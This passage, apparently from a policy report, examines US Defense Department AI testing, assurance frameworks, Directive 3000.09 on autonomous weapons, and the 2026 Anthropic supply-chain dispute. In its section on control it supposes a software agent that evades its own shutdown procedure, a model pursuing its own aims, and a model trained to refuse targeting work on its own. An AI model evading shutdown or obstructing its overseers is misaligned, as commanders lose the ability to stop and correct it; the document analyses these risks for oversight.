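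Two more tools come from the software company Kitware, which describes them in *CDAO JATIC* (2024). One simulates the effects of particular sensors to test whether a model still works on degraded images. The other produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. If the map for a "tank" highlights the road instead of the vehicle, the model may have learned that tanks appear on dirt roads. Kitware's one-year award for the program's second phase was $2.2 million. The company described defense testing as fragmented, with programs building their own tools and little guarantee that these would work together. JATIC addressed that problem, but its use was voluntary.

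### The test manual, the generative AI guidance and the 2025 guidebook

The military distinguishes developmental tests, which engineers run while building a system, from operational tests, in which ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational tests and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Its director, Douglas Schmidt, issued binding procedures for AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December.

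The manual requires a team to prepare an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the development data. Testers must keep it from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to pass. The dataset must represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples, and it should allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also evaluate the model inside the complete system with its human operators and assess how often it performs unintended tasks. Only the director can approve exceptions for systems on the test office's oversight list.

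These requirements are much firmer than the Toolkit's, but they do not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The manual says it will be updated when test procedures for them mature.

Two days after the manual took effect, CDAO released a version of its Toolkit for generative AI. *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a way to apply an earlier CDAO memorandum on governing the technology. A team first uses a prescreening guide to decide whether it needs generative AI. It then works through much the same questions as in the original Toolkit, with 33 additional tools for risks specific to generative AI. CDAO intended this version as a technical resource for the department's components, which would govern their own projects. CDAO (2024) described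 the memorandum as guidance to help components find and address risks, and neither description mentions a test that a system must pass.

In February 2025 the Department of Defense's research and engineering office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. The guidebook acknowledges in its opening pages that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and may change greatly after a small change in the input, and developers often change the configuration. A test result may therefore reveal little about how a component will perform in the next situation or the next version.

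The guidebook advises government test teams to join a project before designers settle on requirements that nobody can test. It also advises them to examine the data and the model as well as the finished system. They can supplement trials with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a certain property. The advice is not mandatory. The first edition left generative AI to later editions.

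Generative AI thus had the weakest coverage. The manual's binding AI procedures excluded it, the guidebook deferred the topic, and JATIC began with image recognition, so only CDAO's voluntary guidance covered it. The test office's exclusion was reasonable, since binding procedures are of little use when no one knows which tests work. But the exclusion did not prevent the technology from being fielded, and by the Iran war of 2026 the targeting system Maven reportedly included a large language model.

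### The claims-based framework of April 2025

A program that follows all this advice produces many separate reports. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to combine them into one argument. Its authors worked at CDAO, the nonprofit research organization MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

One concern is that separate reviews can miss faults that span more than one specialty. A cybersecurity team might test a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither may notice that a printed patch stuck on an object can fool the robot's vision model and make the robot move dangerously. Separate reviews also slow a program down, because developers have to repeat tests and rewrite the same findings for different offices.

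The framework starts with a top-level claim that the system will do what it is meant to do and create no unacceptable risks throughout its life, provided people use it within its defined scope. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that this claim is true. The paper defines assurance as the grounds for sufficient confidence in the claim, and calls a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the case.

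The definition of harm is broader than the one in the system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, because it covers undesirable effects on society and mission outcomes as well as on people, property and the environment. Under this definition, a reconnaissance drone that fails to find the enemy causes harm even if it injures no one and damages nothing. "Undesirable" presumably excludes the damage a weapon is meant to do.

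The work has three phases. To prepare, the team describes the mission, the system and its scope, including foreseeable misuse. It breaks the top claim into smaller ones and decides what evidence each needs and who will review it. To establish assurance, the team tests the system, fixes the problems it finds and tests again until the reviewers accept the case. To maintain assurance, it monitors the fielded system, controls changes such as retraining, and reassesses the system at regular intervals and after major changes. Acceptance effectively lapses if the system is used outside its scope or its risks become unacceptable.

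Kapusta and colleagues set no performance levels or risk thresholds, prescribe no particular test methods, and assign no responsibilities. They present the framework as an overlay on existing processes, and it is not binding. Leaving the thresholds open makes sense for a framework that covers both payroll software and weapons, but it means that system developers set the criteria others will use to express their confidence. An "assured" system is one that the relevant people have accepted, and a program under pressure to deliver could choose easy criteria and sympathetic reviewers. The paper includes people who will be "subjected to the system" among those whose confidence matters, but it does not require anyone to consult them.

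### An assurance case for a vehicle classifier

Suppose an Army unit wants software that flags military vehicles in drone images. An analyst checks every flag and decides whether to report the vehicle. The defined scope is one region, in daylight, with one type of camera, and the software must flag at least 95% of military vehicles and no more than 1% of civilian ones. The top claim is that, within this scope, the software and its analysts will find military vehicles without an unacceptable risk of reporting civilian ones as military. Five smaller claims support it:

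| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test images resemble what the drones will see | Comparison with recent flights over the region | Seasons and enemy equipment change |
| The model meets both error limits | Results on images that the developers never saw | Rare vehicles appear only a few times |
| Camouflage and poor images do not defeat it | Red-team trials and simulated haze or blur | An enemy may find a trick the testers missed |
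| Analysts reject most false flags | Trials with analysts at a realistic workload | Tired or hurried people may behave differently |
| The unit will notice a decline and stop using the software | A monitoring plan and practice in switching it off | The unit may not learn which flags were wrong |

The claim about analysts is the weakest. Suppose the region has 100 military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones. A model that just meets its limits will flag 95 of the military vehicles and 100 of the civilian ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. This happens without any malfunction because civilian vehicles are so common that even a 1% error rate produces many false flags. If the analysts reject 90% of the false flags and keep all the correct ones, 10 civilian vehicles enter the reports as military. If hurried analysts reject only half, 50 civilian vehicles enter the reports and make up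 about a third of the vehicles reported as military.

Evidence on this point is also the hardest to get. Analysts in a trial know someone is checking them, and they may not have just worked a 12-hour shift. Analysts can reject an incorrect flag only if they have information that contradicts it, which the people reviewing the school in Minab apparently lacked. JATIC's tools do not help here because they test models, not the people who use them.

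This claim limits confidence in the whole case. Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that analysts will reject most false flags and 95% sure of each of the other four claims. The probability that all five are true is then at most 70%. It is about 57% if the claims are independent, and it could be as low as 50% if they are not. If more image tests made the reviewer 99% sure of each of the other four, the 57% would rise only to 67%.

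The team would do better to run harder trials with analysts or to require a second source before anyone reports a vehicle. It could also lower the limit on false flags to 0.1%. The model would then flag about 10 civilian vehicles instead of 100, and even the hurried shift would pass on only five. But to show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit, the team would have to test it on 2,995 civilian vehicles without a false flag, up from 299 for the original limit, according to the zero-failure formula.

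### Trust as a goal

In his 2025 slides *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, said the work was meant to ensure that AI systems do what they are supposed to do, that they don't do what they are not supposed to do, and that troops trust them. He added that trust speeds up adoption. The slides carry the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First".

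The third part does not follow from the other two, because troops can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. The word "justified" in CDAO's formula was meant to connect the three parts, but Johnson's summary omits it. He probably took the connection for granted, since the same slides present the Toolkit as a way to document an assurance case. The omission still matters in practice. In the vehicle example, analysts who trusted the software more would reject fewer false flags and report more civilian vehicles as military.

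The second part of the summary, about what systems should not do, is broad enough to include a model that pursues its own aims. Johnson evidently knew that methods for this problem were immature, since he named the "nascency of alignment tradecraft and testing" as one of three conditions that complicated assurance, alongside rapid technical change and a shortage of skilled staff.

By 2026, the office's description of itself on a CDAO web page promised the full confidence of "our warfighters and allies". The passage leaves out taxpayers and regulators, who were on the 2022 and 2024 lists. It is promotional text, not a formal policy change, but it fits the department's growing emphasis on speed.

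### Wallin's study and the auditors' findings

In March 2025 Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Safe and Effective*, a study of how the department tests AI. CNAS (2025) summarized its eight recommendations. The department should identify which features of AI systems create new problems for assurance, and use contracts to get more information about how companies design their products. It should bring operators into development early, make sure they can understand a system's behavior, and keep them talking to testers and program offices. Wallin also asked for common, validated simulation tools, broader policies on test safety, and rigorous metrics for compliance with the responsible AI principles, which were then five years old.

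At the study's launch, Wallin described how the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency moved an AI pilot from a simulator to a real aircraft. The AI had easily beaten a human pilot in simulated dogfights. In the real aircraft, a test pilot sat in the cockpit, ready to take over. Test pilots switched the AI off because of the same novel maneuvers that had excited its developers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The pilots may have distrusted a good system or recognized moves that were safe only in a simulator. Wallin concluded that developers should have involved pilots much earlier.

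Wallin also worried that the department would get bogged down in process if it put personnel software through the same tests as weapons. Jack Shanahan, the former director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the same event that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI. He thought that the services were the best in the world at testing systems that change every few years, but that AI might need updates within hours or days during a war. He suggested training specialists to test AI within combat units. He also warned that racing to field AI before China did would put systems that do not work into battle.

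These are expert opinions. CDAO does not appear to have published figures on how many programs completed a SHIELD assessment or changed a design because of one, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference its tools made.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found in December 2025 that the department's policies for testing weapons did not consistently follow leading practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers help plan acquisitions and test in repeated cycles with continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had addressed none of them by 12 August 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the House and Senate armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

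### The cuts at the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual on AI took effect, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with no more than one senior executive. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Hegseth cited an internal review that found redundant and nonessential functions not required by law, and said these functions impeded the rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected to save more than $300 million a year but gave no breakdown. In their August 2026 letter, the lawmakers were still asking for the analysis behind that figure.

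The size of the cut depends on the starting point. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel when the order came, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The lawmakers' letter, citing the same audit, describes a fall from 126 authorized posts to 30, which matches the "nearly 100" lost posts in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By any of these counts, the office initially lost more than 60% of its civilian positions, and it had regained some by January.

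The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons besides staffing. Even so, the remaining officers told GAO they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of the support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months. GAO did find that the changes had streamlined some processes.

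The officers also worried that the services could avoid operational tests by acquiring new systems through the faster "middle tier" pathway. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Congress had ordered a report on how the cuts affected testing, but the department had not submitted it by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

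GAO examined weapons of all kinds, so its findings do not measure the effect on AI. But the manual's AI procedures rely on this office to judge requests for exceptions, and AI systems require scarce expertise. Schmidt, who had approved the manual, and Nickolas Guertin, another former director of the office, protested in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025) that many of the office's most seasoned testers were "being shown the door". Both were defending their former office, though the auditors later reached a similar conclusion about lost expertise.

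### Offices and tools still operating in 2026

CDAO also lost people. Its February 2025 organization chart (CDAO, 2025) shows units for assurance and for responsible AI. Later that year, DefenseScoop reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical employees, and budget documents stated that the office's technology directorate no longer existed. Andrew Mapes, a CDAO official, defended the office's move under the research and engineering chief, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had freed staff from administrative work and let them move faster. The office continues under a new name, the Super Intelligence Office.

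The assurance tools outlasted the departures, at least nominally. In July 2026 the office's web page *Testing and Evaluation* still offered JATIC and all four test frameworks. The CDAO page for the Responsible AI Toolkit uses the name "Department of War", so someone has edited it since September 2025. CDAO still describes the Toolkit there as a minimum viable product, or basic first version, as it did in 2023.

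The developmental test office also remains, and its website, *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, has a section on AI-enabled systems. The 2025 guidebook was still listed in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* in 2026. The operational test office published *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March under Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth had appointed to run it temporarily. The lawmakers said that by 31 July the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, and they asked for the reports to be restored.

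## Control as human command over weapons and suppliers

An assurance case goes to someone with the authority to accept it. The Defense Department used the word "control" in connection with that authority, which runs down the chain of command from the president to the defense secretary and the commanders below. A system is under control when the people in this chain, and nobody else, can direct, limit and stop it.

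Human command over a system is separate from what AI safety researchers call corrigibility, which is whether the system would accept correction. If a drone obeys every instruction it receives, including those of an enemy who has broken into its radio link, it accepts correction, but its commander has lost control of it. If a software agent has found a way around its own shutdown procedure, its commander still has full legal authority to switch it off, but the order has no effect. Encryption and rules about who may give orders would help with the drone but not with the agent, whose behavior might come to light only in tests designed to look for it.

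Although the "governable" principle calls for an off switch, the department's detailed rules mostly specify who may decide to use a weapon, what evidence they need, and who may switch it off. The officials who wrote these rules generally assumed that the machine would respond to a shutdown command.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" human judgment

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved a new version on 25 January 2023. The directive (Department of Defense, 2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how advanced their software is.

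| Category | Who selects the target | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator selects a target or a specific group of targets | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can intervene and stop it | Human on the loop |
| Other autonomous | The weapon, with no further action by an operator after activation | Human out of the loop |

An operator who fires a homing missile at a particular column of tanks has selected the target, even if the missile steers itself. But if the operator releases a munition to attack any tank of a certain model within a certain area, the weapon selects the target, which makes it autonomous under the directive.

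The policy requires designers to leave the people who command and operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to release a weapon that then finds and attacks targets on its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot, though news reports have often said it does one or the other.

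This flexibility has a practical justification. If 20 missiles approached a ship within 30 seconds, a sailor who had to approve each interception would have a second and a half for each one. The sailor would either approve them with little judgment or act too slowly to save the ship. Someone who decides beforehand where, when and at what kinds of objects the system can fire may exercise more judgment than someone who has to approve each interception.

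However, a standard with no fixed minimum is hard to fail. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the new directive showed the department was serious about policies and processes, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 in 2023, adding a flowchart and a working group to guide programs through the process, but imposed no major new limits.

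Outsiders also cannot see how officials apply the standard. A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Tests and unintended engagements

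The main accident the directive is meant to prevent is an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term includes unacceptable harm to bystanders. Both Patriot accidents of 2003 would qualify, because the crews believed they were firing at missiles.

Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Testers must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which appears only when the parts of a system interact. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms if it behaves in unintended ways. After the initial operational tests, any further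 change to the system requires a check that critical safety features still work.

The directive does not specify a required success rate. It makes the research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West wanted elected representatives and regulators to set such limits, but the directive leaves them to the department that buys the weapons.

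Its definition of failure is broad, covering any inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. A model that had acquired its own aims would fit the definition, although it is not among the examples. The definition also states that minimizing failure does not mean "never engaging targets". Officials have to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, much as system safety engineers accept some risk of accidents.

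The strike on the school in Minab is harder to classify. Planners had selected that building, so in one sense the attack went as intended, but there is no sign that they meant to attack a school. The directive probably would not have helped in any case, because it excludes systems that are not weapons, such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the department should treat the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Programs like Maven would then face the directive's tests, though it would be hard to decide where the weapon ends and ordinary intelligence software begins.

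The directive also excludes cyber operations, so it would not cover an AI agent that chose which enemy computers to attack, no matter how little its operators supervised it.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most new autonomous weapons need the unanimous approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research and engineering chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, the officials check the testing plans, the legal review and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment or targets take it outside the earlier approval.

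Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only objects and not people.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming an enemy's electronics.

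A Patriot battery that fires automatically while its crew watches would normally fit the exemption for defending bases. Defenses of this kind have existed for decades, and having three of the department's most senior officials review each one might add little. But a familiar defensive weapon can still kill friendly aircrews, as the Patriot has. The exemption would not cover a gun that selected human intruders at a base.

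The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress must now receive notice of any waiver.

In October 2026, GAO published a review of AI projects at the department, including software for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. Officials said that projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

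### Switching a weapon off

Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, and the weapon must show them its status. The definition of a supervised weapon also requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

One of the main attractions of autonomous weapons is that they could work where an enemy jams communications, but an operator who has lost contact with a weapon cannot deactivate it. A drone flying at 150 kilometers per hour covers 50 kilometers during a 20-minute loss of contact. Limits on time and area then have to replace the operator's ability to stop the weapon, and the commander has to exercise judgment before launch.

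Such limits help with many faults, because a drone that misidentifies trucks can do so only inside its assigned area. But the limits are also software, and they work only if the weapon follows them. Designers can make them more dependable by adding simple, separate hardware, such as a timer that cuts power to the warhead. The timer would work regardless of why the drone's software failed, so it could appeal both to engineers worried about ordinary bugs and to those worried about misalignment.

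### The Political Declaration

The United States promoted similar rules abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department presented the first text in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and issued a revised version on 9 November. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer.

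The measures closely resemble the department's own policies. Those on defined uses, testing and deactivation follow its "reliable" and "governable" principles. Under the measures, states should also have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, review new capabilities for compliance with international law, and train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and avoid relying on it too readily. The February text also committed states to keeping humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November text omitted this commitment, though the US government adopted its own rule on the subject in 2024.

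The declaration is a political promise that creates no new legal obligations and provides for no inspections or penalties. States that endorse it remain bound by the law of war. It is useful mainly because it gives governments a common list of good practices, which diplomats can cite when another country's army ignores them. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and like Directive 3000.09, it leaves each state to judge its own compliance.

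### Anthropic's refusal

The directive and the declaration deal with a government's control over its own weapons. In early 2026 the department faced a different problem when a company that supplied one of its most important AI models refused to allow two uses of the model.

In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic said its model Claude was reportedly the department's most widely deployed frontier model. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept prohibitions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. After the department decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use", Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according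 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but said that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). This was an argument about reliability in the department's own sense, and the directive's testing rules exist to address the same concern. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was partly about its intrusiveness, which better software would not reduce.

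According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the department worried that Anthropic might disapprove of some military operations and try to limit Claude's use in them. The department had not publicly proposed to put Claude in an autonomous weapon. Its concern grew after Anthropic asked how it was using Claude, which had reportedly played a part in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On this view, even a model that works perfectly is not dependable if it becomes unavailable when its maker objects.

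The department could also argue that it already had laws, tests and senior reviews to prevent the use of unready weapons, and that officials who answer to elected leaders should apply them, rather than executives who answer to a company's owners. If every supplier of software, engines or fuel could veto a class of missions, commanders would have to negotiate with them during a war.

Anthropic's case is stronger if the limit reflects a fact about the product. Manufacturers routinely tell armies that a component will fail above a certain temperature, and Directive 3000.09 instructs commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their design and testing. Anthropic presumably knew more about Claude's faults than most officers did. The directive was also a weak substitute, for Anthropic, for a contractual limit, because the deputy secretary could waive its senior review and the department could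 rewrite it. Three months after the dispute began, the president ordered the department to rewrite it.

A manufacturer who rates an engine for a certain temperature does not usually forbid the army to exceed it. The army may run the engine hotter in an emergency and accept the risk. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted its limits to bind even a commander who understood the danger. The main disagreement was over who should have the final decision, which no reliability test could have settled.

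OpenAI announced an agreement with the department at the end of February, shortly after the government turned against Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes. The contract terms OpenAI published also barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI planned to run the models on its cloud service, with its own cleared staff involved, and presented these arrangements as additional safeguards. It maintained that the contract held the department to the policies in force when the two sides signed.

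The language on human control is less restrictive than it seems, because Defense Department Directive 3000.09 does not generally require a person to approve each attack. Anthropic had asked for a limit independent of the department's policy, whereas OpenAI accepted that policy as the limit, which left the decision with the chain of command.

### The supply-chain designation and the courts

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it, allowing up to six months for the transition. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military reportedly used Claude in its targeting system, Maven. The department was relying on a product it had just called a danger to national security, which could mean that it had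 exaggerated the danger or that its dependence was as serious as it feared.

Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) identified them as section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, and section 4713 of title 41, which covers government contracting.

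| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Section 3252 | Temporarily blocked the designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Section 4713 | Declined to pause the designation |
| August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Section 3252 | Found the designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Section 4713 | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

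The Washington court's decision left the San Francisco injunction in place because the two courts were dealing with separate designations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the broader ban remained blocked, but the Congressional Research Service incorrectly wrote in April that the decision had undone the injunction. The appeals judges acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war, according to MeriTalk.

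The government also narrowed its position in court. Hegseth's original order had barred contractors from any business with Anthropic. Justice Department lawyers said the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the department. It would not even prevent them from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence for its February and March actions "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

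The Washington court reached the opposite result in September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling concerned the department's power to exclude a supplier and did not establish that frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

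The Computer and Communications Industry Association called the decision troubling and argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their status. The worry is reasonable, because a company that announces a limit lets the buyer look elsewhere, while one that hides a flaw gives the buyer no chance to prepare. If both can lose their government business as supply-chain risks, suppliers have less reason to be open about what their products cannot safely do. The department could answer that replacing a model already in its systems takes time, as the six-month transition shows.

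Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The September decision allowed the department to bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on those systems. The San Francisco court had ruled against the other designation.

### The supplier clause of the 2026 memorandum

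In June 2026 Trump extended the department's position to every supplier of AI for national security. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which replaced the Biden-era memorandum, requires agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can significantly change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. These requirements appear under "assurance", next to a requirement that systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

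The clause covers what a supplier could do, even if it does not intend to do it. A promise never to switch off a model would not satisfy it if the company kept the technical means to do so. A model that runs on the company's servers is hard to fit within this rule because the company can stop the servers. Agencies could require a copy on government computers and limit contractors' access to it, but they would then depend on their own staff to maintain it.

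Sometimes a supplier has a good reason to intervene. If a company discovered that its latest update made a model mistake ambulances for military trucks, an ordinary customer would want the update withdrawn at once. Under the 2026 memorandum, the company would have to tell the government and wait for approval. That protects troops from losing a system in the middle of an operation, but it leaves the faulty model in use until an official acts. A contract could address both risks by naming an official who is available at any hour and requiring that the previous version be kept ready.

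The clause is less clear about refusals that a company trains into its model. If Anthropic had trained Claude to decline to help select targets, the use would fail without anyone at the company intervening. Under the clause, an agency could count this either as a supplier preventing use of the system or as a known property of the product it had chosen to buy. The clause also names only companies and adversaries as possible sources of interference, so the chance that a model might obstruct its users on its own falls under the general requirement of controllability.

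The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with its policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

### The revision of Directive 3000.09

The 2026 memorandum also gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. Trump wanted the update to support the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". He did not specify whether the senior review, its exemptions or the standard of human judgment should change.

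In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American forces. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing US troops, and warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems. Allies might respond to an accident by withdrawing access to their bases or airspace. DefenseScoop's report on his questions, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), noted that the department had disclosed little about past reviews.

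Others asked for limited changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July for tighter definitions, because officials and commentators often confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Some members of Congress wanted to put rules into law so that the department could not waive or rewrite them alone. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

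By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no one had publicly reported that the department had issued the revision. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so those committees should know before the public does.

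Meanwhile, Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. The officials in charge aim for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Unless a new directive takes effect first, the command's weapons will need the tests and approvals required by the 2023 directive.

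## The argument that safety brings military advantage

Tests, training and senior reviews take time, and a department that thinks it is in a race has to justify spending it. Between 2023 and 2025, officials usually did so by arguing that safety work would help the United States win. No single document contains the whole argument, but their statements supply three premises:

1. The United States is competing with China, and military advantage goes to the side that fields better AI sooner.
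2. Commanders and troops use only systems they trust.
3. Well-founded trust comes from testing and other assurance work.

If all three hold, safety work gets AI into use faster and so brings an advantage.

### The adoption strategy and Hicks's statements

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which CDAO developed and Hicks released on 2 November 2023, replaced the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. It aimed for "decision advantage", which broadly means making better decisions faster than an opponent. CDAO defined this as a competitive condition with five outcomes: awareness of the battlefield, adaptable planning, resilient supply, efficient business operations, and "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Safety is not one of the five outcomes,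 although greater precision would prevent some accidents.

The strategy also contains a pyramid called the AI hierarchy of needs, with good data at the base, analytics and metrics in the middle, and responsible AI at the top. CDAO described responsible AI as an approach that follows the five ethical principles "while delivering better, faster insights", and called sound testing and assurance processes "imperative" for it. The pyramid has no layer for AI that is fast or powerful but not responsible. On paper, all of the department's AI would be responsible, so the department would not need to choose between responsibility and capability.

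Hicks tied safety to advantage more directly. At the launch she said the main reason for adopting AI was decision advantage and added that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to Clark's *DOD releases AI adoption strategy* (2023). Four months later she told a conference that in the competition with China, the advantage would always go to the country that uses AI "better, faster, smarter and safer", quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI* (2024).

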